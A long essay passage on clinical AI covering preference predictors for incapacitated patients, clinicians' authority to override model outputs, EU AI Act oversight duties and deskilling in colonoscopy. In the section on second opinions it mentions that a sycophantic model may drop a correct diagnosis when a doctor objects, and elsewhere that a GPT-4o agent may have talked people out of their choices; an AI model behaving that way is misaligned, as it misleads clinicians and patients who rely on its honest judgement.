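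Recorded conversations rose from 3.6% to 15.2% of appointments with high-risk patients. The increase lasted in a trial covering 40 weeks and 20,506 patients, with rates of 3.4% before and 13.5% after, as Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*. Clinicians had already been receiving emails about their own and their colleagues' numbers for about a year, so this feedback probably does not explain the rise. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the text message. Conversations were also counted whenever a clinician filed a note on a set template, and clinicians who know that colleagues are ahead of them can file more notes without listening any better.

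The effects on treatment are less clear. Among patients who died, 7.5% received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days, compared with 10.4% before the system was introduced. The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.70, but after adjustment for clinic and time period it was 0.25. This result needs to be replicated, because the estimate depends so much on the adjustment and only 24 patients in the comparison group received treatment that late. Deaths in hospital, use of intensive care and enrolment in hospice did not change. Manz and colleagues did not measure patients' mood or quality of life, which the conversations are supposed to improve.

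The score also missed many of the patients who died during the study, as 622 of the 1,417 had not been in the high-risk group. About two-thirds of the high-risk patients were still alive when the study ended, but a patient who lives for years loses little by having talked about what matters to her. A mortality score is therefore much better suited to starting these conversations than to limiting treatment.

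Later work has not changed this picture much. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a 2024 trial with 4,450 high-risk patients, found that combining prompts to clinicians with prompts to patients brought only a marginal improvement. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2026 review, reports that predicting death remains the most studied use of such models, and that researchers have extended it to people in residential care. Better predictions will not help much if oncologists lack the time to talk with patients. Manz and colleagues suggest also directing future prompts to palliative care teams and other staff.

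### How relatives decide now

When a patient cannot decide and has left no instructions, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, most often a close relative. Under the standard of substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. The other common standard, best interests, is to choose the option that would be best for the patient's overall wellbeing. The law differs from place to place. Most US states list relatives in a fixed order of priority for acting as surrogate. In Singapore, doctors need not follow a proxy's instructions about resuscitation and must consider the patient's best interests.

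Researchers test how well surrogates know patients' wishes by giving a patient and a relative the same imagined scenarios separately. The patient says whether she would want, for example, a ventilator after a severe stroke, and the relative predicts her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

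Talking about the subject beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate in those studies. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites similar findings, although relatives who had discussed the matter were less likely to say they did not know. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care, so even a relative who accurately remembers what the patient wanted may report an old view.

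Deciding for a patient is hard on relatives too. Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* describes a review of 40 studies, which found that at least a third of surrogates suffered stress, guilt or doubt. The factor that most often eased this distress was knowing what the patient would have wanted.

Doctors do not always act on patients' wishes, even when they could find them out. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. Hospital staff need to ask such patients what they want, write down the answer and read it before they turn to a model that predicts it.

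### Two ways to predict a choice

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a rule based on what most people want could predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative could. The rule used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were easier than average, which is why the surrogates did better than 68%.

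Annette Rid and David Wendler later developed this idea into a proposal for a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about treatment in many situations and record each person's age, sex, religion and other characteristics. A statistical model would then estimate what someone with the patient's characteristics would want. If 90% of people like the patient would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced dementia, the patient probably would too.

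A personalised predictor would draw on the patient's own words and choices. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of text. The text could come from the patient's emails and social media posts, health records and past treatment decisions, questionnaires, or exercises in choosing between imagined treatments. Relatives could add their own knowledge of the patient. Doctors could then use the model to predict what the patient would choose, how certain they would be, and how far they would want their family to decide.

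### Whether the better guess respects the patient more

The argument for using a predictor is that if a surrogate's job is to choose as the patient would have, a more accurate source does that job better. When surrogates are right 68% of the time, 32 patients in 100 get a decision they would not have made. If a tool were right 80% of the time, 12 fewer patients would. A hospital that refused to use it would have to explain to those 12 why a relative's mistake was more respectful. The argument is strongest for patients who have nobody to speak for them.

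Critics reply that respect depends on how people reach a decision as well as on what they decide. The philosophers Nathaniel Sharadin and Stephen John argue that a decision made for a patient should rest on reasons that would have mattered to that patient. For example, an 84-year-old woman may refuse a ventilator because she dreads dependence, not because other women her age refuse one. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox add that respecting autonomy means understanding a patient's own reasoning, which comes from knowing the patient and her story.

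Earp and colleagues think this holds software to a higher standard than people. If a son correctly reports that his mother would refuse dialysis, nobody objects if he cannot say why. But the son is passing on something she told him. A model that inferred the same refusal from her browsing and purchasing histories, which Earp and colleagues list among the possible data, would attribute to her something she never said, even if the inference was right.

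The objection is weaker when the model leads people to something the patient actually said. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man who once told a friend by email that he would never want to be kept alive like the friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. The family can read the email and judge whether he meant it, which may help them more than the model's prediction.

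People may also care how others work out their wishes. Someone might accept a survey-based estimate but object to a program reading her private messages. Earp and colleagues would let people choose in advance whether to allow a predictor and which data it may use. That addresses the problem for people who have been asked, but most people have not even completed an advance directive, so a hospital would often have to guess what they would have allowed.

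A deeper difficulty is whether the model should predict what a patient would choose or what his values support. Suppose a man is so afraid of needles that he would refuse a drip, though he badly wants to live. Predicting his choice would favour withholding the drip, even though his values favour giving it. Earp and colleagues say a predictor should follow his values. But the available tests score a model on how well it matches what people say they would choose, so a high score would not show that it follows their values.

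A prediction of a patient's preferences is therefore best treated as evidence about her, not as her consent. Used this way, it can also help people who reject substituted judgement. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions to improve decisions about a patient's best interests.

### Families and costs

Relatives who have acted as surrogates are more open to preference predictors than the debate might suggest. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using them. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. But the surrogates wanted to control how the prediction was used, and some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care or that it would be biased against minorities.

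Their wish for control may be hard to satisfy. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* points out that US courts put substituted judgment ahead of best interests, so a clinical team might feel bound by a prediction of what the patient would choose, even if the family rejects it. A daughter who knows her mother well would then have to argue that the prediction is wrong.

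Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to see the prediction unless the patient had wanted it used. Families should also receive counselling about it, they say, and people would remain responsible for the decision. They add that a disagreement might reveal a relative's own motives, such as grief or money. These safeguards help, but they depend on people being able to treat the prediction as one piece of evidence among several. Doctors often fail to do that with a model's diagnosis, and frightened relatives are unlikely to find it easier.

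Cost can influence a predictor's results even if nobody intends it to. The original proposal included insurance status as one of the characteristics. If people without insurance tell a survey that they would refuse intensive care because they could not pay for it, the model will predict that poorer patients want less treatment. Leaving out insurance status would not fully solve this, because address or occupation can reveal much the same thing. Language models can also be biased. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave biased answers to a substantial share of questions written to expose bias by ethnicity, age and diagnosis, including questions about pain relief and where people would prefer to die.

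Ignoring cost altogether would also be wrong, because some patients care about it. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) built a trial version of an AI proxy, and some of the people who tried it complained that it had overlooked the financial burden on their families. A patient is entitled to consider that burden, but a hospital or insurer that will save money if she refuses treatment should not decide for her how much it matters.

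### What the recent tests found

Starke and Jox, who had doubted the personalised predictor, later built one of the first working models with their colleagues. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The researchers trained three models, one on demographic facts, one on information likely to be in a health record, and one on richer personal data. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. This is good evidence that a model can predict a person's answer to one yes-or-no question better than their partner can. However, even the most accurate model was wrong for about three people in ten, and it was tested on survey respondents rather than patients in intensive care.

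Language models have reached similar accuracy. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy. In one experiment it was right 53% of the time after seeing five of a person's earlier answers and 64% after ten, and further answers improved its accuracy little. Newer models may do better, but a person's first few answers may not contain enough information to predict the rest.

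Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study in which language models simulated 1,052 people after long interviews, and they write of reaching "something like 85% accuracy" in medicine. But the study's 85% was relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model scoring 85% matches 0.85 × 80%, or 68%, of their answers.

An experiment by Sim and colleagues shows how such figures can mislead. Fifteen people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, considered resuscitation in five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. Each person recorded a choice, then read the recommendation and reasoning of a GPT-4o agent that had been given their stated values. They said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those 65 it had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen.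 The agent's recommendation matched their first choice in only 56 cases (75%).

The agent may have helped those people see what they really wanted, or it may have talked them out of it. They could at least have objected. An unconscious patient cannot, and her relatives may be easier to persuade than she would have been. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* notes that once a patient has lost capacity, there is no true answer to check a prediction against. Tests therefore cannot fully establish how accurate a predictor is for the people who need it.

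### The prediction in a family meeting

Suppose the woman had hit her head when she fell and could not answer questions. The surgeon meets with her son and a nurse from the nursing home to decide about her hip. The surgeon should first ask the son, "What would your mother say if she could sit here with us?", which is easier to answer than "What do you want us to do?" The nurse should then read out what the woman said about hospital and when she said it. Nobody should show a prediction until after that, and then only if the son wants to see it or his mother had asked for it.

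The doctor might say, "A program estimates that about 65 in 100 people like your mother would choose comfort care. It gets about three people in ten wrong, and it doesn't have your knowledge of her." If the program drew on her own writing, the doctor shows the son the passages. If it also drew on his answers to a questionnaire, its agreement with him partly reflects those answers and should not make anyone surer of what she would want.

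When the son and the prediction differ, the group should look for a reason. He may know that she refused hospital last winter because of one miserable stay, and that she changed her mind afterwards. If he has no idea what she would want, the estimate may relieve him of some of the burden. A hospital should not follow the prediction by default, because doctors would then act on a weak guess, only 70% accurate, whenever a family was too tired to argue. Whoever has legal authority decides with the doctors, and they record their reasons.

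When a man with advanced dementia has no family, an estimate based on population data may be the only clue to his earlier wishes, so it deserves some weight. But someone independent of the hospital's budget should spend time with him and then speak for him, because how he responds when staff touch or move him is evidence that surveys don't contain.

Staff should not use a predictor for a patient who has made a clear statement that covers the situation, unless there is good reason to think she changed her mind. They also should not use one if she objected to such tools. If she can still express a choice, even slowly or with help, staff should ask her instead.

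A hospital should withdraw the tool for everyone if tests on people like its own patients show any of the following:

- It is no more accurate than relatives or a simple rule, and brings no other benefit, such as relieving families.
- It wrongly predicts refusal more often for one group, such as older, disabled or poorer people. An overall accuracy figure can hide this.
- Its answer changes when someone rewords the question or alters only the patient's insurance.
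- Relatives and doctors who see a deliberately wrong prediction usually follow it, even when the patient's own words contradict it.

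## Giving clinicians real authority to depart from the output

Suppose the 84-year-old woman with the broken hip chose comfort care on her doctor's advice, although the model had recommended surgery, and died in her own room eleven days later. At the end of the month, a manager receives a list of every decision that departed from the model, with deaths within 30 days marked in red. The hospital allows doctors to override the model, and this doctor had written down a good reason. But the list has no column for reasons, and the doctor has to defend the decision to someone who never met the patient, which will make it easier to agree with the model next time.

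A right to override the model does little for a clinician who has no time to examine the case, cannot tell when the model is likely to be wrong, or expects trouble for disagreeing. In 2023, Lisa Bannon described in the *Wall Street Journal* a cancer nurse in California whose hospital's software flagged a patient for sepsis. The nurse thought the patient's leukaemia explained the abnormal results. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but said she risked discipline if she was wrong. She drew his blood as the protocol required, and he did not have sepsis. A needless blood test may be justified to catch sepsis early, but the rule left her little real choice.

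Software can discourage clinicians from disagreeing with its output even when nobody threatens them. Omeljančiuk and colleagues give the example of a program that moves straight to the next scan when a radiologist accepts a finding, but prompts for a justification when the radiologist disagrees. If each justification takes a minute and the radiologist disagrees with 15 findings in a shift, agreeing with all of them saves 15 minutes.

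Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians in Atlanta. Of these, 43 would trust an AI's advice for a stable patient, but only 25 would trust it for a critically ill one, when clinicians also have the least time to check it. The researchers showed mock alerts to 11 clinicians, and eight preferred the design that did not mention growing acceptance of the AI.

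Pressure from colleagues can also be useful. The Penda clinics in Kenya used comparisons with colleagues to encourage clinicians to act on red alerts, most of which were sound. A hospital may therefore count overrides, but it should count mistaken acceptances too. A doctor who is 70% sure the model is wrong should usually override it for the patient's sake, but if only mistaken overrides lead to a meeting with the manager, accepting the output is safer for the doctor.

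### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote in 2004 of a "responsibility gap" that opens when a machine learns to behave in ways its operator cannot predict. It then seems unfair to blame the operator, and it may be unclear who else to blame. Omeljančiuk and colleagues think this is happening in medicine. Most clinicians and patients believe that clinicians should answer for an AI's errors, but a clinician at the bedside cannot find out why the model gave a particular answer. Omeljančiuk and colleagues borrow the phrase "responsibility choreography" for cases where clinicians still take the blame after losing the power to decide.

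However, medicine has always shared responsibility among many people. The woman's surgeon relies on a laboratory, a radiologist, the maker of the metal implant and the committee that wrote the guideline, and could not check all their work. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept this but reply that each of those people can explain their contribution and others can question it. When a model's output largely determines the decision, nobody may be able to reconstruct how it arose.

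The philosopher Alex John London has pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They could do so responsibly because they knew what it did for patients and how often it caused harm. Hospitals can similarly settle much of the question of who is responsible when a model's reasoning is opaque. The developer can answer for testing the model and disclosing its known failures, the hospital for choosing it and checking that it works on local patients, and the clinician for errors that a competent person with adequate time would have noticed. If a surgeon approves a recommendation in under a minute because the schedule allows no longer, whoever set the schedule should share the blame.

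### Disagreement as a second opinion

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) compares a model's diagnosis with a colleague's second opinion. Two qualified doctors with the same evidence are peers, so each should become less sure when they disagree. The doctor in charge may still reject the colleague's view but must give a reason. They can compare their reasons until one persuades the other or they agree that they need another test.

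Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor cannot settle a disagreement with a model by exchanging reasons, because the model does not respond to them. A doctor who instead adjusts the model's settings until it gives the expected answer no longer has an independent check. If the doctor accepts the output, nobody can explain the diagnosis, but a doctor who rejects it may be dismissing a more accurate source without knowing where it went wrong. They imagine a reliable colleague who disagrees with a diagnosis and dies before explaining why. The doctor should not simply adopt the colleague's view, because nobody could then answer for it.

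They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor may proceed if the model confirms their diagnosis, but another doctor must give an opinion if the model contradicts it. The rule assumes that the doctor diagnoses first. In a shorter article, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they recognise that a doctor might instead start from the model's answer and work backwards to a matching diagnosis. They suggest that software could prevent this by responding only after the doctor has given a view.

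Doctors can now argue with a language model, which weakens one of Kempt and Nagel's premises. A doctor can ask why the model suggested a heart problem and may learn of a test result worth checking. But a sycophantic model may abandon a correct diagnosis when the doctor objects, and models can produce arguments for wrong answers as fluently as for right ones. Even if a model gives better reasons than a human colleague, only the colleague can be held accountable to the patient or her family for the decision.

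The rule could take a lot of doctors' time. In the melanoma experiment, the doctor and the model disagreed in 505 of 1,508 cases, so a second doctor would have had to examine a third of the lesions. Even if doctor and model were each right 95% of the time and made their errors independently, they would disagree on about 10% of yes-or-no questions (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Kempt and Nagel accept that the need for care can outweigh their concerns where no doctor is available at all.

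In a reply, Jongsma and Sand object that agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, since the doctor and the model may both be wrong. With Giorgia Pozzi, they have since argued against having any single rule. Their 2026 paper, *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describes an imaginary 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A model recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor would rather give no drugs and watch the patient closely. Guidelines leave the choice open, and the patient is afraid of bleeding again.

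A second doctor might delay treatment or propose yet another option. Pozzi and colleagues recommend finding out what the disagreement is about. The doctor may have facts that the model lacks, or may weigh the same facts differently. Both may even be cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding. The doctor could also follow the model's advice in part, for example by giving a short course of blood thinners.

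### What to do about a disagreement

Pozzi and colleagues are right that one rule cannot settle every case, but a busy doctor still needs somewhere to start. The following steps reserve Kempt and Nagel's second doctor for disagreements that another doctor can help with. If waiting is dangerous, the doctor should first start the treatment that is safest and easiest to stop.

1. Recheck the inputs. The doctor makes sure that the model had the patient's kidney results and the history of bleeding, and looks again at the scan. If a fact was wrong or missing, the doctor corrects it, runs the model once more and keeps both outputs. Checking a guideline may help too. In *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), health workers in China described comparing AI answers with published research. One always sided with the textbook, which is risky if the textbook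 is older than the evidence the model used.
2. Ask a human colleague if the dispute is about the facts or what they mean. The colleague should hear about the case before learning what either the doctor or the model concluded. Otherwise, the second opinion may only repeat one of the first two.
3. Ask the patient if the dispute is about which risk to take. A second doctor cannot say whether this patient should fear a clot more than another bleed. When the doctor already suspects that the answer depends on this, the patient should come before the colleague.
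4. Record the reason. Two sentences are usually enough: "Program advised full dose. Patient bled badly last year, understands the risk from the clot and prefers monitoring; scan again in a week."

If the doctor and the model still disagree, the doctor decides with the patient, and arranges a further check when the choice can be reversed. A doctor who follows the output despite serious doubts should also record why, because that reason may later matter as much as a reason for departing from it.

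### Five requirements for human control

A doctor can follow these steps only if the hospital allows for them. Omeljančiuk and colleagues propose five requirements for "meaningful human control", a term from debates about automated weapons. They use it to mean the working conditions a clinician needs to exercise practical wisdom. They apply most of the requirements to three kinds of tool.

| Requirement | Image reader | Risk score | Note-taking tool |
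|---|---|---|---|
| Primacy of clinical judgement | A flag, or the lack of one, does not settle the diagnosis | The score is evidence, and the clinician may choose a different course | The clinician corrects the draft and remains its author |
| No forced automation | Disagreeing is as easy as accepting | Nobody penalises a justified departure from the default | The clinician has time to review the draft |
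| Traceability and explainability | The radiologist knows its tested accuracy, its known failures and whose scans it learned from | The clinician knows which facts it uses and what it assumes, such as that patients take all their tablets | The clinician knows what it may omit or reword |
| Transparency towards patients | Patients know that AI helped to read the scan | Patients know that AI helped to form the recommendation, and what the alternatives are | Patients know that AI is processing the conversation and how staff will use the record |
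| Retained clinical authority | The radiologist decides whether to consult it | The clinician decides whether to use it | The clinician decides whether to rely on it |

The second requirement most directly addresses the manager's list. Omeljančiuk and colleagues note that under EU law, people should be aware that they may rely too much on a model, but awareness does little if accepting the output is always the quickest way to get the work done. They want hospitals to protect clinicians from audits and performance targets that penalise justified departures from the output.

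The third requirement is less demanding than it sounds. A radiologist should know, for example, that a model was trained mostly on data from younger patients and tends to miss pelvic fractures, but does not need to understand how the neural network works internally.

Under the fifth requirement, hospitals decide which tools to buy and clinicians decide which to use in a given case. Omeljančiuk and colleagues add that a patient's right to consent to treatment should not include a right to limit the clinician's choice of tools. That is reasonable for software that measures a tumour, but not for an AI scribe that records the patient's voice.

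They also propose that an institution's demands should give way when they conflict with a clinician's ability to act as a moral agent. But a hospital that wants radiologists to work faster may be trying to shorten the wait for patients whose scans no one has read yet, and those patients also have a claim on the radiologist's time.

### When the clinician's judgement is worse

The first requirement lets a clinician set aside a recommendation that conflicts with the patient's values, the clinical context or the clinician's "own professional assessment". The last ground could cover almost any override, including those by the Danish family doctors who largely ignored an accurate test because it came from an AI.

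People can do serious harm by overruling a machine that is right. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a roller coaster at the English theme park Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. They found little research on comparable cases in medicine, perhaps partly because a patient whose doctor wrongly ignored a warning is hard to tell apart from one whose doctor missed the disease.

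Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that a clinician has a duty to use a tool that reduces error, but not to defer to it. This does not fully answer the worry, because a stubborn doctor can open the output, ignore it and claim to have used it. The doctor's authority needs a limit, which can depend on the reason for the override. A doctor who names a fact the model lacked, or something the patient said, should be free to depart from the output without asking permission. A doctor who simply distrusts the model should tell the people who chose it so that they can test it again, because overriding it one patient at a time does not help anyone find out whether the distrust is justified.

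Some overrides will not fit this division. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient looks ill before she can say why, and a hospital that demanded an immediate reason would lose her warning. She should be able to call a doctor or order another check on a hunch, but withholding a treatment that an accurate model recommends requires stronger grounds.

The primacy of clinicians' judgement also cannot mean that they personally review everything. In the Swedish screening trial, software decided which mammograms needed a second reader, and women were no worse off. Clinicians can exercise their authority over such a task by deciding whether to delegate it, monitoring the results and taking the task back if the results get worse.

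Reviewers should judge an override by what the clinician knew at the time. The woman with the broken hip and her doctor both expected her to die within weeks, so her death is not evidence that the doctor was wrong.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to developers, which it calls providers, and to the organisations that use their systems, which it calls deployers. In health care, the deployer is usually the hospital.

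Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it.

Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A doctor who faces punishment for justified overrides arguably lacks that authority. But the Act does not explain what an override is meant to protect, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues point out that a system can have a working override button in a hospital that discourages doctors from using it.

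Neither duty applies yet to medical AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, is 2 August 2028. For the separately listed uses, such as emergency triage, it is 2 December 2027. The rules generally apply to systems already on the market only once their design changes significantly. A note-taking tool that is neither a medical device nor on the list may fall outside both articles.

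The amendment also softened a duty that already applied. Developers and hospitals previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to support staff in developing it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Once Article 26 applies, hospitals will still need competent people to oversee high-risk systems.

The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equal or better protection, so that the overlapping parts of the AI Act can be limited. These limits can apply to the developer's duty under Article 14 but not to the hospital's under Article 26, so the hospital's duty looks safer. However, Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes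 a separate proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI. If lawmakers moved medical devices to the part of the Act where most of its duties do not apply directly, hospitals could also lose the Article 26 duty for those devices.

### What professional and international bodies ask for

Under most guidance, a person should be able to overrule a model, but the guidance differs on how often a person must make the decision. Pozzi and colleagues quote three of the positions below. Balsano, Cabitza and colleagues (2025) set out the Italian position in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, writing for Italy's society of internal medicine.

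| Body or statement | What it asks for | Room for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association, 2024 | Set points at which a qualified person can intervene or override the output | "Few exceptions" |
| World Health Organization, 2021 | Clinicians can override a system's decisions | A person need not make every decision |
| Montreal Declaration, 2018 | A person makes the final decision when it affects someone's life or quality of life | Where time and circumstances do not permit it |
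| Italian Society of Internal Medicine, 2025 | The final clinical judgement always stays with the physician | None stated |

These differences matter for a system that refers people with diabetes to an eye specialist without a doctor checking each result. The American position could allow such a system as an exception, but the Italian position seems to rule it out, even where the alternative is no screening. Balsano and colleagues base their caution partly on studies in which language models had not proved better than clinical judgement. That reason has weakened, because models have since outscored doctors on many written cases. Their other reasons, including empathy and the danger that managers will use AI mainly to cut costs, do not depend on whether models or doctors are more accurate.

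None of the positions gives clinicians much help in deciding when to override the output. Pozzi and colleagues complain that phrases such as "when necessary" leave the decision to the individual clinician, who may reject a reliable system simply because they dislike it.

### Who pays when it goes wrong

Fear of blame varies widely among clinicians. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys in which 12% to 85% of respondents worried about accountability when AI contributes to a wrong diagnosis. The pooled figure was 38%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 9% to 73%, so it is a poor guide to how common this worry is among clinicians in general.

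Two experiments suggest that US doctors have some reason to worry about rejecting an AI's advice. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and two co-authors asked about 2,000 US adults to act as jurors in the case of a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, the jurors judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, they did not similarly favour the doctor for rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

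Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. About 50% did when the AI had also missed the bleed, though that difference could be due to chance. The share was about 73% when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had rejected its finding. People tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told the AI's error rates.

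A radiologist who knew of these results might accept doubtful findings to be safe and send patients for unnecessary scans and biopsies. But the participants read short summaries, did not deliberate as a jury and knew from the start that the patient had come to harm. Neither experiment tested whether a good reason, written down at the time, would have protected the doctor.

Under the Bolam test in English law, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. Since the later Bolitho case, the judge must also find that this opinion stands up to logical analysis. While doctors remain divided about a model, the test can protect both those who follow the model's advice and those who do not. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a model's better average accuracy is not enough to oblige a doctor to use it. The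 paper proposes that this duty also depend on whether an institution has endorsed the model and whether the model meets minimum standards of transparency.

The American Medical Association also holds that an organisation that requires doctors to use an AI system, and so prevents them from reducing the risk of harm, should bear the resulting liability. A hospital liable for harm caused by forced agreement would have a strong reason to make sure doctors can override the system in practice.

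Written reasons matter in court as well as on the ward. If the son of the woman with the broken hip sued, the manager's list would show only that the doctor overrode the program and that she died. The hospital would need the doctor's note to explain the override, because the note records what the program recommended, what information it lacked and what the woman said she wanted.

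## Keeping clinicians' own skills

A doctor's authority to override a model helps patients only if the doctor can still judge a case without the model. The doctor who saw the woman with the broken hip had to know that a slow heartbeat can make someone black out, and think to ask what she remembered. Doctors who lose these skills through disuse, and trainees who never learn them, will catch fewer of a model's mistakes. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel to look for growths.

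### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer unless the doctor removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

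The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

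Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 colonoscopies on days without it (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). With the software on, they found adenomas in 186 of 734 colonoscopies (25.3%). If deskilling explains the whole fall, using the software made up for only about half of the loss it had caused.

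The endoscopists found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. They found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they don't suggest that the doctors had begun to miss the most dangerous growths.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes a commentary in which Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, a stronger claim than the study's design can support.

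### What else could explain the fall

Once the software arrived, the trial randomised days, but the comparison with the months before was not randomised, so something else may have changed. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggests that doctors may have found less because they were busier and more tired.

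The increase came after Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres gave the freed appointments to people waiting for diagnostic examinations. The endoscopists may have done about as many colonoscopies in total as before, which makes overwork less likely, but on different patients, who may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for age and sex, but the records gave no reason for the examination in 37% of cases.

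A change in patients would also explain the disappointing result with the software on. In an earlier trial, the same product raised detection by about a fifth. If the later patients had fewer adenomas and the doctors were as skilled as before, we would expect a rate of 22.4% without the software to rise to about 27% with it. The actual rate of 25.3% is not far from that. The figures therefore fit a loss of skill, a change in patients, or both.

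Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. A doctor who hurried on days without the software would find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. Zhou also notes that detection was low throughout, at 25.7% overall without AI, compared with a US target of 35%. The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that these falls may partly reflect unusually high rates drifting back towards normal.

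Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors had changed their habits instead. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but the difference matters to the hospital because a reminder may correct a habit, while a doctor who has lost a skill needs retraining.

In one of several letters the journal published about the study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to something else, such as making sure they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. In their view, the change becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool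 is absent or wrong. They may be right, but the study did not measure whether the doctors had got better at anything else.

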